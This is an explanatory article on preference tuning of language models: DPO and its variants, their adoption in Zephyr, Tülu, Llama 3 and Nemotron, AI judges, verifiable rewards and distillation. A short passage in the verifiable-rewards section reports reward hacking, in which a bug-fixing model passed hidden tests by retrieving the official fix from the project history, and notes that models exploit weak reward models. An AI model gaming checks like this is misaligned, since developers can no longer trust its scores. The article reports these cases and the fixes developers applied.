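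With DPO, a model that isn't flexible enough can learn the wrong preference even from unlimited, perfectly clean data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with three answers, A, B and C, which start out equally likely and have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The toy model has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. Because nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the number to favor A over C, which makes B, the best answer, less likely.

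If $\beta$ is 1 and other comparisons are rare enough to ignore, the probabilities end up at about 67% for A, 9% for B and 24% for C. The average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. A separate reward model could give each answer its own score, and reinforcement learning on those scores would raise the average reward. Real language models have billions of parameters, but still far fewer than the number of possible answers, so the problem could arise in them too, though the toy example can't show how often.

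The quality of the reference model also matters, because DPO measures progress relative to it. In the table, the rejected answer is about 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one before training. If training moved the chosen answer's log-probability to −11.5 and the rejected answer's to −10.5, the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.644, but the rejected answer would still be 2.7 times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, warn that training can get stuck while the rejected answer is still more likely, because the updates weaken as the margin grows.

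Yang and colleagues also conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best RLHF model makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. This seems too strong, because the derivation doesn't require that condition. With the reference model in the table and $\beta = 0.1$, the best RLHF model also favors the rejected answer if that answer's reward is less than 0.2 below the preferred answer's. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, DPO would reach the same optimum.

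### Four variants and what each one changes

**IPO** (identity preference optimization) gives the margin a fixed target. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the difference between the two log-ratios is 5. The second row of the table has a difference of 2, so training would raise it to 5 and lower it if it went higher. IPO's derivation also doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). But the target is still relative to the reference model, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model favored the rejected answer strongly enough.

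**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single answers labeled good or bad, so it could use the thumbs-up clicks that don't fit a loss built on pairs. It is named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, and it treats each answer as a gain or loss against a baseline. *KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, reported results as good as or better than those of methods that use pairs. According to *MR-Align* (2025), the method also works well with unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

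**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so one training run covers both SFT and preference tuning. It needs no reference model.

**SimPO** (simple preference optimization) uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, so it needs no reference model. If the chosen answer in the table had 6 tokens and the rejected one had 4, their averages before training would be −2 and −2.5. SimPO would already rank them correctly, but it also requires the chosen answer's average to be higher by a set margin.

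These changes seem to matter less than the number of papers about them suggests. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and tested it on grade-school math problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored about 4 points higher, but with so few runs and so many comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

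The order changed in a smaller comparison at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO came first with 85.8% and DPO second with 83.9%. Math problems with one correct answer are also a narrow test of methods designed for human preferences. Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from broader experience in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, where he says the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

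## How direct preference optimization spread through open-weight models

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO on 29 May 2023, but Zephyr-β, the first chat model trained with it to attract wide attention, did not appear until October. By the summer of 2024 Mistral, Meta and Nvidia had trained open-weight models with DPO, and by the end of that year OpenAI was selling it to customers as a service.

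### Open attempts at RLHF before DPO

In early 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce the full InstructGPT recipe, as Lambert recalls in his RLHF course. Most open chatbots stopped at SFT, but StableVicuna was an exception.

Memory was one obstacle to using PPO. According to *RS-DPO* (2024), which combines DPO with rejection sampling, one or two mid-range GPUs cannot train even a 7-billion-parameter model this way.

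Data was another obstacle. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, written in November 2023, put the cost of a preference dataset broad enough for a good reward model at millions of dollars. One free alternative was OpenAssistant, a dataset released in April 2023 to which more than 13,500 volunteers had contributed. It contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. StableVicuna's developers used it for both SFT and PPO. In May 2024, Lambert told Stanford students that it was still the only human-made dataset of its size that had been released.

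DPO eased the first problem but not the second.

### The missing dataset and the low learning rate

No one found data and settings that made DPO work well until about autumn. The data was UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written answers that GPT-4 had scored. It cost far less than human comparisons and covered a wide range of requests.

The setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Zephyr's developers used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, 40 times lower than their rate for SFT. Few people would have tried such a low value first, since the usual default in machine learning, according to Interconnects, is 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 600 times higher. A plausible reason for the low rate is that the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so large steps can quickly move the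 model far from its starting point.

Lambert thought the low rate was clearly necessary, but suspected something about UltraFeedback also helped. He co-authored both Zephyr and Tülu 2, the model that followed it, so his account of this period is first-hand but not neutral.

### Zephyr: a small model with no human comparisons

A team at Hugging Face built Zephyr from Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. They then made one preference pair from each UltraFeedback prompt, taking the answer with the highest average score as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. They set $\beta = 0.1$, and training typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

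Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons, scored 6.86. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 questions. Zephyr won 90.6% of these comparisons and Llama 2-Chat won 92.7%. Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models at math and coding, and its developers did not try to make it safe.

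To see what DPO itself added, Tunstall and colleagues trained the same base model in four ways, with one pass through the data at each stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The third row matters most for the argument. At least on MT-Bench, training the model to imitate the best answers made it worse, while training it to compare them with inferior ones made it better. The paper describes DPO's gain as large on both tests, but the AlpacaEval difference is 0.4 points and the margin of error on each figure is about 1.2. Further passes through the data raised the final model's scores, although by then it ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a sign of overfitting.

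### Tülu 2: the same recipe at 70 billion parameters

Tunstall and colleagues left open whether DPO would work on much larger models. In November, a team at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, answered this with Tülu 2, built on Llama 2. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) reports that the team copied Zephyr's data and settings, including the learning rate, and trained the 70-billion-parameter version for about a week. According to Interconnects, it was the team's first run at that size to converge and give strong results.

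Here is what DPO changed in the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Scored by | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 7.49 | 7.89 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | answer key | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | answer key | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| BBH (reasoning) | answer key | 68.4% | 66.0% |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | software tests | 68.5% | 68.9% |
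| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | answer key | 53.6 | 35.8 |

DPO left most of the model's measured abilities about the same and, if GPT-4's ratings are a good guide to people's, made it better to use. The exception was TydiQA, where scores fell sharply. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that was mostly English, and suggest adding other languages at both training stages.

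### What GPT-4's scores can show

Both papers report gains mainly on tests that GPT-4 grades, and GPT-4 had also scored the training data. A model can therefore do better on these tests by learning GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them. Interconnects describes this as a possible form of contamination that is hard to measure. UltraFeedback also contained questions from TruthfulQA, so Ivison and colleagues left that test out of their comparisons.

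Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor models trained on its own output, as well as long answers, even when those answers are wrong. DPO made the largest Tülu 2 model's answers 40% longer on average, though they were still only about half as long as Zephyr's.

Human votes give some idea of how far off the scores were. On AlpacaEval, the largest Tülu 2 model beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4, by 95.1% to 91.2%. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models, the Tülu model was rated 1110 in December 2023 and the same version of GPT-4 was rated 1158. That gap means people would pick GPT-4's answer about 57% of the time. On MT-Bench, which has fewer questions but grades each answer, the two models placed in the same order as in the human votes.

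### Mixtral, Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

Mistral was the first well-known company to say it had used DPO in a major release, Mixtral Instruct, which it published in December 2023. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe the model's training in only a few lines of *Mixtral of Experts*. They used SFT on an instruction dataset, then DPO on "a paired feedback dataset", but they don't say who or what judged the pairs.

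Mixtral Instruct's Arena rating was 1121, the highest of any open-weight model at the time. Llama 2-Chat had 1077, so voters would have preferred Mixtral about 56% of the time. Mixtral's lead over GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 was four points, practically a tie. These ratings are better evidence of quality than Zephyr's scores because they come from human votes. But Mistral published no results for the model before DPO, and Mixtral's base model also outperformed Llama 2 on most tests. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much DPO contributed.

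Meta's change of method carried more weight because the company had already made RLHF work at scale. It had used PPO in the final stage of training Llama 2-Chat. For Llama 3, it tried PPO again but chose DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can check. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how thoroughly Meta tuned PPO.

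Llama 3 switched to DPO but kept much of Meta's earlier recipe. Meta still collected human comparisons and trained a reward model on them. In each of six rounds, it used rejection sampling, typically with 10 to 30 answers per prompt, to produce data for SFT. It then ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, whose answers came from the best models of the previous rounds. This reduced the mismatch that arises when DPO learns from another model's answers. Meta also discarded pairs that raters had found nearly equal.

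Meta made two changes to the loss. It excluded the special tokens that mark where a message starts and ends. These tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss was raising and lowering their probability at once, which sometimes made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to keep the chosen answers likely. With these changes and $\beta = 0.1$, it used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate Zephyr used in 2023, so DPO evidently does not always need such a small rate.

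Nvidia offers the clearest view of what DPO added at a very large scale, because it tested its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 after every stage. It ran DPO on about 160,000 pairs and then three rounds of its own variant, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). These are the results in *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024):

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After one round of RPO | After three rounds |
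|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) had little effect. Nvidia's researchers found that the chosen answers became less likely during training, even when they were good, and that longer training improved some scores while lowering others.

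RPO addresses this by taking into account how much better one answer is than the other. A reward model scores both answers, and the loss trains the chat model until the gap between its implicit rewards matches the gap between the scores. If the reward model gives two answers 4.0 and 3.9, RPO trains toward a margin of 0.1, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. The gain on IFEval is large, and it was measured without a GPT-4 judge. However, RPO training also used a larger dataset of 300,000 pairs with a looser quality filter, so the new loss may not explain all of the gain.

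### DPO as a cloud service

On 17 December 2024 OpenAI added preference fine-tuning to the services it sells to developers. A customer uploads a file of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and OpenAI uses DPO to tune a private version of GPT-4o. OpenAI recommended this for tone, style and similar qualities, where a good answer is easier to recognize than to define. Microsoft offered DPO for GPT-4o through its Azure cloud, and Amazon later offered it for its own Nova models.

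DPO suits this kind of business because the customer supplies one file and the provider runs one training job. With PPO, somebody would have to train and check a reward model for each customer and watch for over-optimization. Customers don't need to understand the mathematics, and they don't get the model's parameters.

The service doesn't show that OpenAI trained its own chatbots with DPO. A year earlier, Interconnects had not heard of DPO being used in any commercial model behind a paid interface, and knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it.

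### Whether reinforcement learning is worth its cost

Critics mainly argued that DPO can learn only from the answers in its dataset because it has no reward model to score new ones. Its defenders replied that open developers were using it to train good models for very little money.

Xu, Fu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), using two dialogue datasets and two sets of programming problems. PPO did better on all four. They argued that PPO had done badly in earlier academic comparisons because of poor settings, and recommended using large batches, rescaling the reward signal, and gradually updating the reference model to follow the model being trained. On competition programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% when allowed ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's slightly larger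 AlphaCode.

The programming experiments are weaker evidence about chatbots than they seem, because software tests determined the reward and could score PPO's new answers exactly. A reward model trained on human preferences is often wrong, which reduces the advantage of scoring new answers.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by Ivison and others at the Allen Institute, is more useful for chat models because it changes one ingredient at a time. The researchers started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT and tested it on facts, reasoning, coding, chat, safety and truthfulness. The largest effects they found were:

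| Change | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Better preference data | 8 points, in following instructions and truthfulness |
| PPO instead of DPO | 2.5 points in math, 1.2 in general areas |
| A larger reward model | 5 points in math, little elsewhere |

In May 2024, Lambert presented early results in which DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons helped a little and DPO on UltraFeedback helped more. Switching to PPO with the same data brought a further gain, most visibly on a newer version of AlpacaEval. Lambert concluded, "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

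The Allen Institute nevertheless stayed with DPO for its next model, Tülu 3, in November 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on the same prompts. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The researchers had trained the reward model only once and had not tried to improve it. They accepted that PPO might do better with more work, but argued that this work would also take more compute.

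An earlier test in the same paper shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. The team started with a model whose average score was 55.7 and trained it on UltraFeedback with several methods. The best scores were 57.3 for length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, 55.5 for PPO, 55.2 for ordinary DPO and 52.9 for SimPO. But the team tried six settings for length-normalized DPO and only one or two for each of the others. Scores across those six settings ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, a wider spread than between the methods' best scores, and training on the data three times instead of once lowered the score by 3.9 points.

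Better data helped Tülu 3 too. Replacing UltraFeedback with the team's own mixture, which had about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion one, added 1.8 and 3.3 points respectively. The number of distinct prompts mattered more than the number of pairs. When the team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining answers to the same prompts, the average score hardly changed. The choice of AI judge made little difference, with averages between 56.6 and 57.3 for the five they tried.

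A third factor is sampling from the current model, which PPO always does. People often confuse this with the choice of algorithm. The Tülu 3 team got better results from DPO when some of the pairs included an answer from the model they were about to tune. Part of PPO's advantage in the Ivison study may therefore come from this sampling rather than from reinforcement learning itself, and Meta's repeated rounds would have given DPO some of the same benefit.

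The experiments suggest that well-tuned PPO produces a slightly better chat model from the same data. A group with a few machines will rarely find an extra point or two worth 14 times the computation, especially if it could spend the money on better data, though a large laboratory may reasonably decide otherwise.

### Where developers use DPO now

Developers of open-weight models still used DPO in 2025, but mostly as a middle stage between SFT and training on verifiable rewards, or as one part of a larger offline stage. Tülu 3 already followed this order. Lambert lists four later examples from outside China:

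| Model | Developer | Release | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | July 2025 | On reasoning traces, after SFT |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | On reasoning traces, after SFT |
| LFM2 | Liquid AI | November 2025 | Length-normalized, before a final stage with verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 | Nvidia | December 2025 | Combined with a method that learns from single good or bad answers |

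Developers used DPO in SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 to improve reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. This goal has little to do with the conversational polish that made Zephyr popular.

The data has also changed. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, explain delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than the quality of the chosen one. They started with a model that solved 76.0% of GSM8K's math problems and took training answers from two weaker models, which solved 75.7% and 44.4%. SFT on the stronger of these two models' answers lowered the score to 70.3%, and SFT on the weaker one's lowered it to 46.4%. DPO with the stronger one's answers as chosen and the weaker one's as rejected raised it to 81.5%.

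So a developer can make useful pairs without asking anyone to judge them. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumed that the larger model's were better. Such data contains no human preferences and no AI judgments of the individual answers.

Using DPO in a real model still took a lot of trial and error. During Olmo 3's development, models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The team also found that the better of two SFT models could perform far worse than the other after DPO, so they couldn't choose a starting point by test scores alone.

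In 2026, Lambert judged that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works particularly well when a developer has trained on the output of many different models, as with Olmo, and may add less in a cleaner training recipe. He also thinks most large laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that are harder to run but can produce better models.

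## Replacing human raters with AI judges and automatic checks

Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained on preferences taken from GPT-4's scores instead of human comparisons of answers, a method called AI feedback. In late 2024, Tülu 3 added a training stage that replaced human raters with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as comparing a math answer with an answer key or running tests on a program.

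An AI judge estimates which answer is better, as a human rater would. An automatic check tests only whether an answer meets a fixed condition. If two answers to 17 × 24 both end in the correct result, 408, a check of the result gives them the same reward even if one is unreadable. An AI judge would probably choose the readable one, but it might also choose a wrong answer, such as 418, if it is well explained.

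| | Human comparison | AI feedback | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Raters' time, perhaps $5 to $6 per comparison for Llama 2-Chat | Computation to run the judge | Building problems and checks, then a great deal of computation |
| What it can judge | Anything a rater understands | Anything a model can assess from written guidelines | Answers with a condition that software can test |
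| Typical failure | Raters disagree or miss errors | The same bias runs through all the labels | The model passes the check without doing the task |

### From one prompt to a preference pair

In the UltraFeedback dataset, an example of AI feedback, GPT-4 rates the four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5, with separate ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For instruction following, the annotation instructions in *UltraFeedback* (2023) define a 1 as an irrelevant answer, a 4 as one with minor deviations, and a 5 as one that meets every requirement.

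Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three sentences on the causes of the French Revolution, and GPT-4 gives these scores:

| Answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three accurate sentences | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B: five accurate sentences | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| C: three sentences, one with a wrong date | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
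| D: a paragraph about Napoleon | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.50 |

Zephyr's rule makes A the chosen answer and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. Pairing A with B teaches the model to respect the length limit, pairing it with C teaches the model to get dates right, and pairing it with D teaches the model to stay on the subject, which it probably does already. The DPO loss treats all three pairs alike because the scores aren't used after the pair is formed.

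### How well AI judges match people

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Lee and colleagues, was an early test of whether AI feedback could match human feedback. On three summarization and dialogue tasks, AI feedback improved the model about as much as RLHF did. When people compared the two resulting models directly, they preferred each at a similar rate. AI feedback still helped when the judge was the same checkpoint that training had started from, so the judge did not have to be a stronger model.

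Lee and colleagues also tried using the AI judge's scores directly as rewards during reinforcement learning. This worked better than the usual method of first training a reward model on the judge's labels.

These results date from 2023 and cover tasks where human preference is a reasonable standard of quality. They are weaker evidence about answers whose mistakes an ordinary reader would miss.

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. Any gap between the two carries over into training. If people like two answers equally but an AI judge picks the longer one 70% of the time, a reward model trained on the judge's labels would score the longer answer about 0.85 points higher. More labels from the same judge would make that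 estimate more precise without removing the bias. The review notes that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason, and mentions recent work on using a small set of good human labels to correct a large set of biased AI ones.

During the development of Olmo 3, some of the Allen Institute's models scored better on hallucination tests yet seemed to make more things up in use. Geng and Lambert attribute this to length bias.

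Judges have also changed since UltraFeedback. A *generative reward model* writes out some reasoning, such as a list of criteria or a check of the solution, before naming the better answer. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training such judges, measures their accuracy by how often their verdicts match known labels. Those labels must come from outside the judge, so a better judge reduces the need for them but doesn't remove it.

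Nvidia found that reasoning helps but does not solve the problem. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), its report on a large open-weight model, says that larger chat models are increasingly prone to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable. With generative judges, "substantial failure cases still remain". Nvidia responded by building a judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself and training it on more data.

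### Pairs that need no judge

The 2025 work on delta learning, in which DPO on pairs of weak answers improved a stronger model, removed the judge. As Geng and Lambert describe, the researchers started with the Tülu 3 recipe, in which a pool of 22 models answers each prompt and GPT-4o picks the best answer and a worse one. They first replaced the pool with two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Then they replaced GPT-4o with a rule that the larger model's answer counts as the better one.

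This can work because the DPO loss depends on the difference between two answers. If the smaller model skips steps more often than the larger one, the pairs push the trained model away from skipping steps, which can help even if it already skips fewer steps than both of them. This explanation is plausible, but it requires the larger model's answers to be better, because if they are only wordier, the trained model would learn to be wordy.

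Olmo 3 combined the size rule with an AI judge. It deliberately included answers from weak models in the pool that the judge scored, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and added pairs based on model size. SmolLM3 used a similar mixture.

### How verifiable rewards work and how models cheat them

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward model gives way to a rule with a constant $\alpha$:

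$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A common way to train on this reward is to have the model write several answers to the same problem and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. If $\alpha$ is 1 and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer is then 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while each wrong one is 0.25 below it and becomes less likely.

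When all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. For one of its coding models, Nvidia removed every problem that the model solved in eight out of eight attempts, which left 3,500.

Automatic checks work for more than math and code. Tülu 3's training data covered 25 types of instruction that a program can test, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, though counting paragraphs doesn't measure their quality.

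The method needs no raters during training, but it takes a lot of computing power. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way for about 28 days on 224 GPUs. Scores were still rising when the team stopped. Someone also has to build the tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, describes more than 10,000 environments for training agents on software and terminal work.

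An automatic check verifies only what it tests, so a model can pass it without doing the intended work. When Nvidia trained a model to fix software bugs, it based the reward on hidden tests, which the model could pass by finding the official fix in the project's later history. Nvidia deleted that history from the task's files and blocked the commands that could download it again. Rewarding the final result can also reinforce bad steps along the way, so Nvidia separately penalized malformed reasoning and commands.

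Lambert lists over-optimization as the main difficulty with RLHF and generalization as the main difficulty with verifiable rewards. A model that gets better at problems with answer keys may not get better at other tasks.

### Where preference tuning sits in Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Tülu 3 has three training stages:

1. SFT on about 940,000 prompts.
2. Preference tuning with DPO. The full collection has 354,192 preference pairs, and each model trained on a selection from it.
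3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts, for math and precise instructions.

Because the Allen Institute published scores after each stage, the contributions are easy to separate. These are the results for the smallest and largest versions, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters:

| Test | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: final | 405B: SFT | 405B: DPO | 405B: final |
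|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH (competition math) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

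Preference tuning produced nearly all of the gain in chat and most of the small model's gain in math, although people now associate math with verifiable rewards. On the large model, however, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and verifiable rewards then raised it by 7.4. Preference tuning was still important, but models wrote the answers and GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged them.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, changed the proportions in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Lambert describes four stages:

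1. SFT on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning examples from an earlier model, R1-Zero.
2. Large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, until scores on many tests levelled off.
3. Rejection sampling from the result to build about 800,000 examples for SFT, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning and the rest general requests.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning that mixes verifiable rewards for reasoning with reward models for general preferences.

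R1 introduces preference tuning only in its fourth stage, after training mainly on verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 had used the reverse order, adding a small run on verifiable rewards after preference tuning. Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same pattern as R1.

### The 2026 recipes: specialists, rubrics and distillation

By 2026 many developers had stopped pushing one model through every stage. They trained separate specialists for coding, search, chat and so on, then combined them through *on-policy distillation*. The final model, called the student, writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject (the teacher) assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. The training signal at token $y_t$, given the text $s_t$ before it, is

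$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the signal is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. A signal for each token is far more detailed guidance than an automatic check, which usually produces one number for a whole answer.

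Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash was the first to document the method in its current form, according to Lambert. *MOPD* (2026), the Xiaomi team's later paper, reports that the combined model matched or beat the relevant specialist on most tests. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers adopted the method.

Distillation is limited because the teacher model can score only what the student model writes. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, distillation closed 90% of the gap between the student and its specialist teacher on a test of customer-service conversations with tools, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nvidia's researchers think the student rarely wrote the lines of reasoning that the teacher had learned from other data.

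Distillation passes on whatever the specialists learned, so it does not itself replace preferences. The question is what scored the specialists' open-ended answers.

| Model | Reward for open-ended answers | What people still supplied | Role of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (February) | Rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models | Expert-written answers as examples of style; science questions made with vendors | Final stage, to recover skills lost along the way |
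| DeepSeek-V4 (June) | A generative reward model guided by written rubrics | A "minimal" set of annotations | Combines more than ten specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | A generative reward model that compares two answers | Difficult search tasks made with vendors, among other data | Combines more than ten specialists, in two rounds |

Z.ai mixed three kinds of reward because each has a weakness. Rules are precise but cover few cases. Outcome reward models give steady scores, but the model in training can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

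*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from RLHF. DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model, which gives a single learned score and needs extensive human annotation to train. Instead, the model being trained judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both the answers and the judging. DeepSeek reports better performance with few human labels. One obvious risk is that a model that misses an error while writing may also miss it while judging.

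*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, combined verifiable rewards with the model's own rubric-based judgments. For its successor, Moonshot trained nine specialized teacher models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Nvidia kept RLHF and put its specialist chat model through several rounds, looking for weaknesses after each one and collecting data to fix them. Its AI judge can follow principles that the developers write, so they could change what counted as a good answer without retraining the judge. Nvidia also added RLHF data when training another specialist model to follow instructions and stick to facts, because training on those goals alone risked "behavioral collapse". This is fairly direct evidence that a model with plenty of automatic rewards can still need preference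 tuning.

It is weaker evidence about human raters. As Lambert points out, much of the feedback in what people call RLHF now comes from AI.

### A proof, a condolence letter and a medical question

Whether human preference data is obsolete depends on the task.

Automatic checks can almost entirely replace human raters for mathematical proofs. If the model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, software can check every step, so a rater's opinion adds nothing about correctness. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to pose. Proofs written in ordinary language need a judge, which can be another model. Nvidia's training data for proofs includes examples of writing them, verifying them, and checking those verifications. Comparisons are still useful when two proofs are valid, because a mathematician might prefer the one that explains why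 the theorem is true.

A **condolence letter** is at the other extreme. Software can check that it has the right name and a reasonable length. A model can judge whether it is tactful, but the standard it applies has to come from people. Z.ai found that training purely on model-written answers tends to produce writing that is "often verbose, formulaic", which is a poor fit for a condolence letter. Its remedy was to train the model on answers by skilled human writers. Those answers are demonstrations, so even here there is an alternative to the comparisons RLHF originally used. But people can often recognize a false note in a letter more easily than they can write a good one, which is the old argument for comparisons.

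The **medical question**, in which a person on blood pressure pills asks about ibuprofen, falls in between. Whether the drug can raise blood pressure is a matter of fact, but a rater without medical training is a poor judge of it. A doctor can instead write a rubric that requires the answer to mention the risk, ask which pills the person takes, and suggest talking to a pharmacist. A model then checks the answer against each item.

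*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) tested a version of this on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by distillation from a teacher model that could see the rubric. The student's score rose from 0.169 to 0.215, compared with 0.172 when the teacher saw a reference answer instead. The gain disappeared when the student trained on answers the teacher had written, so the rubric helped only when the teacher used it to guide the student's own attempts.

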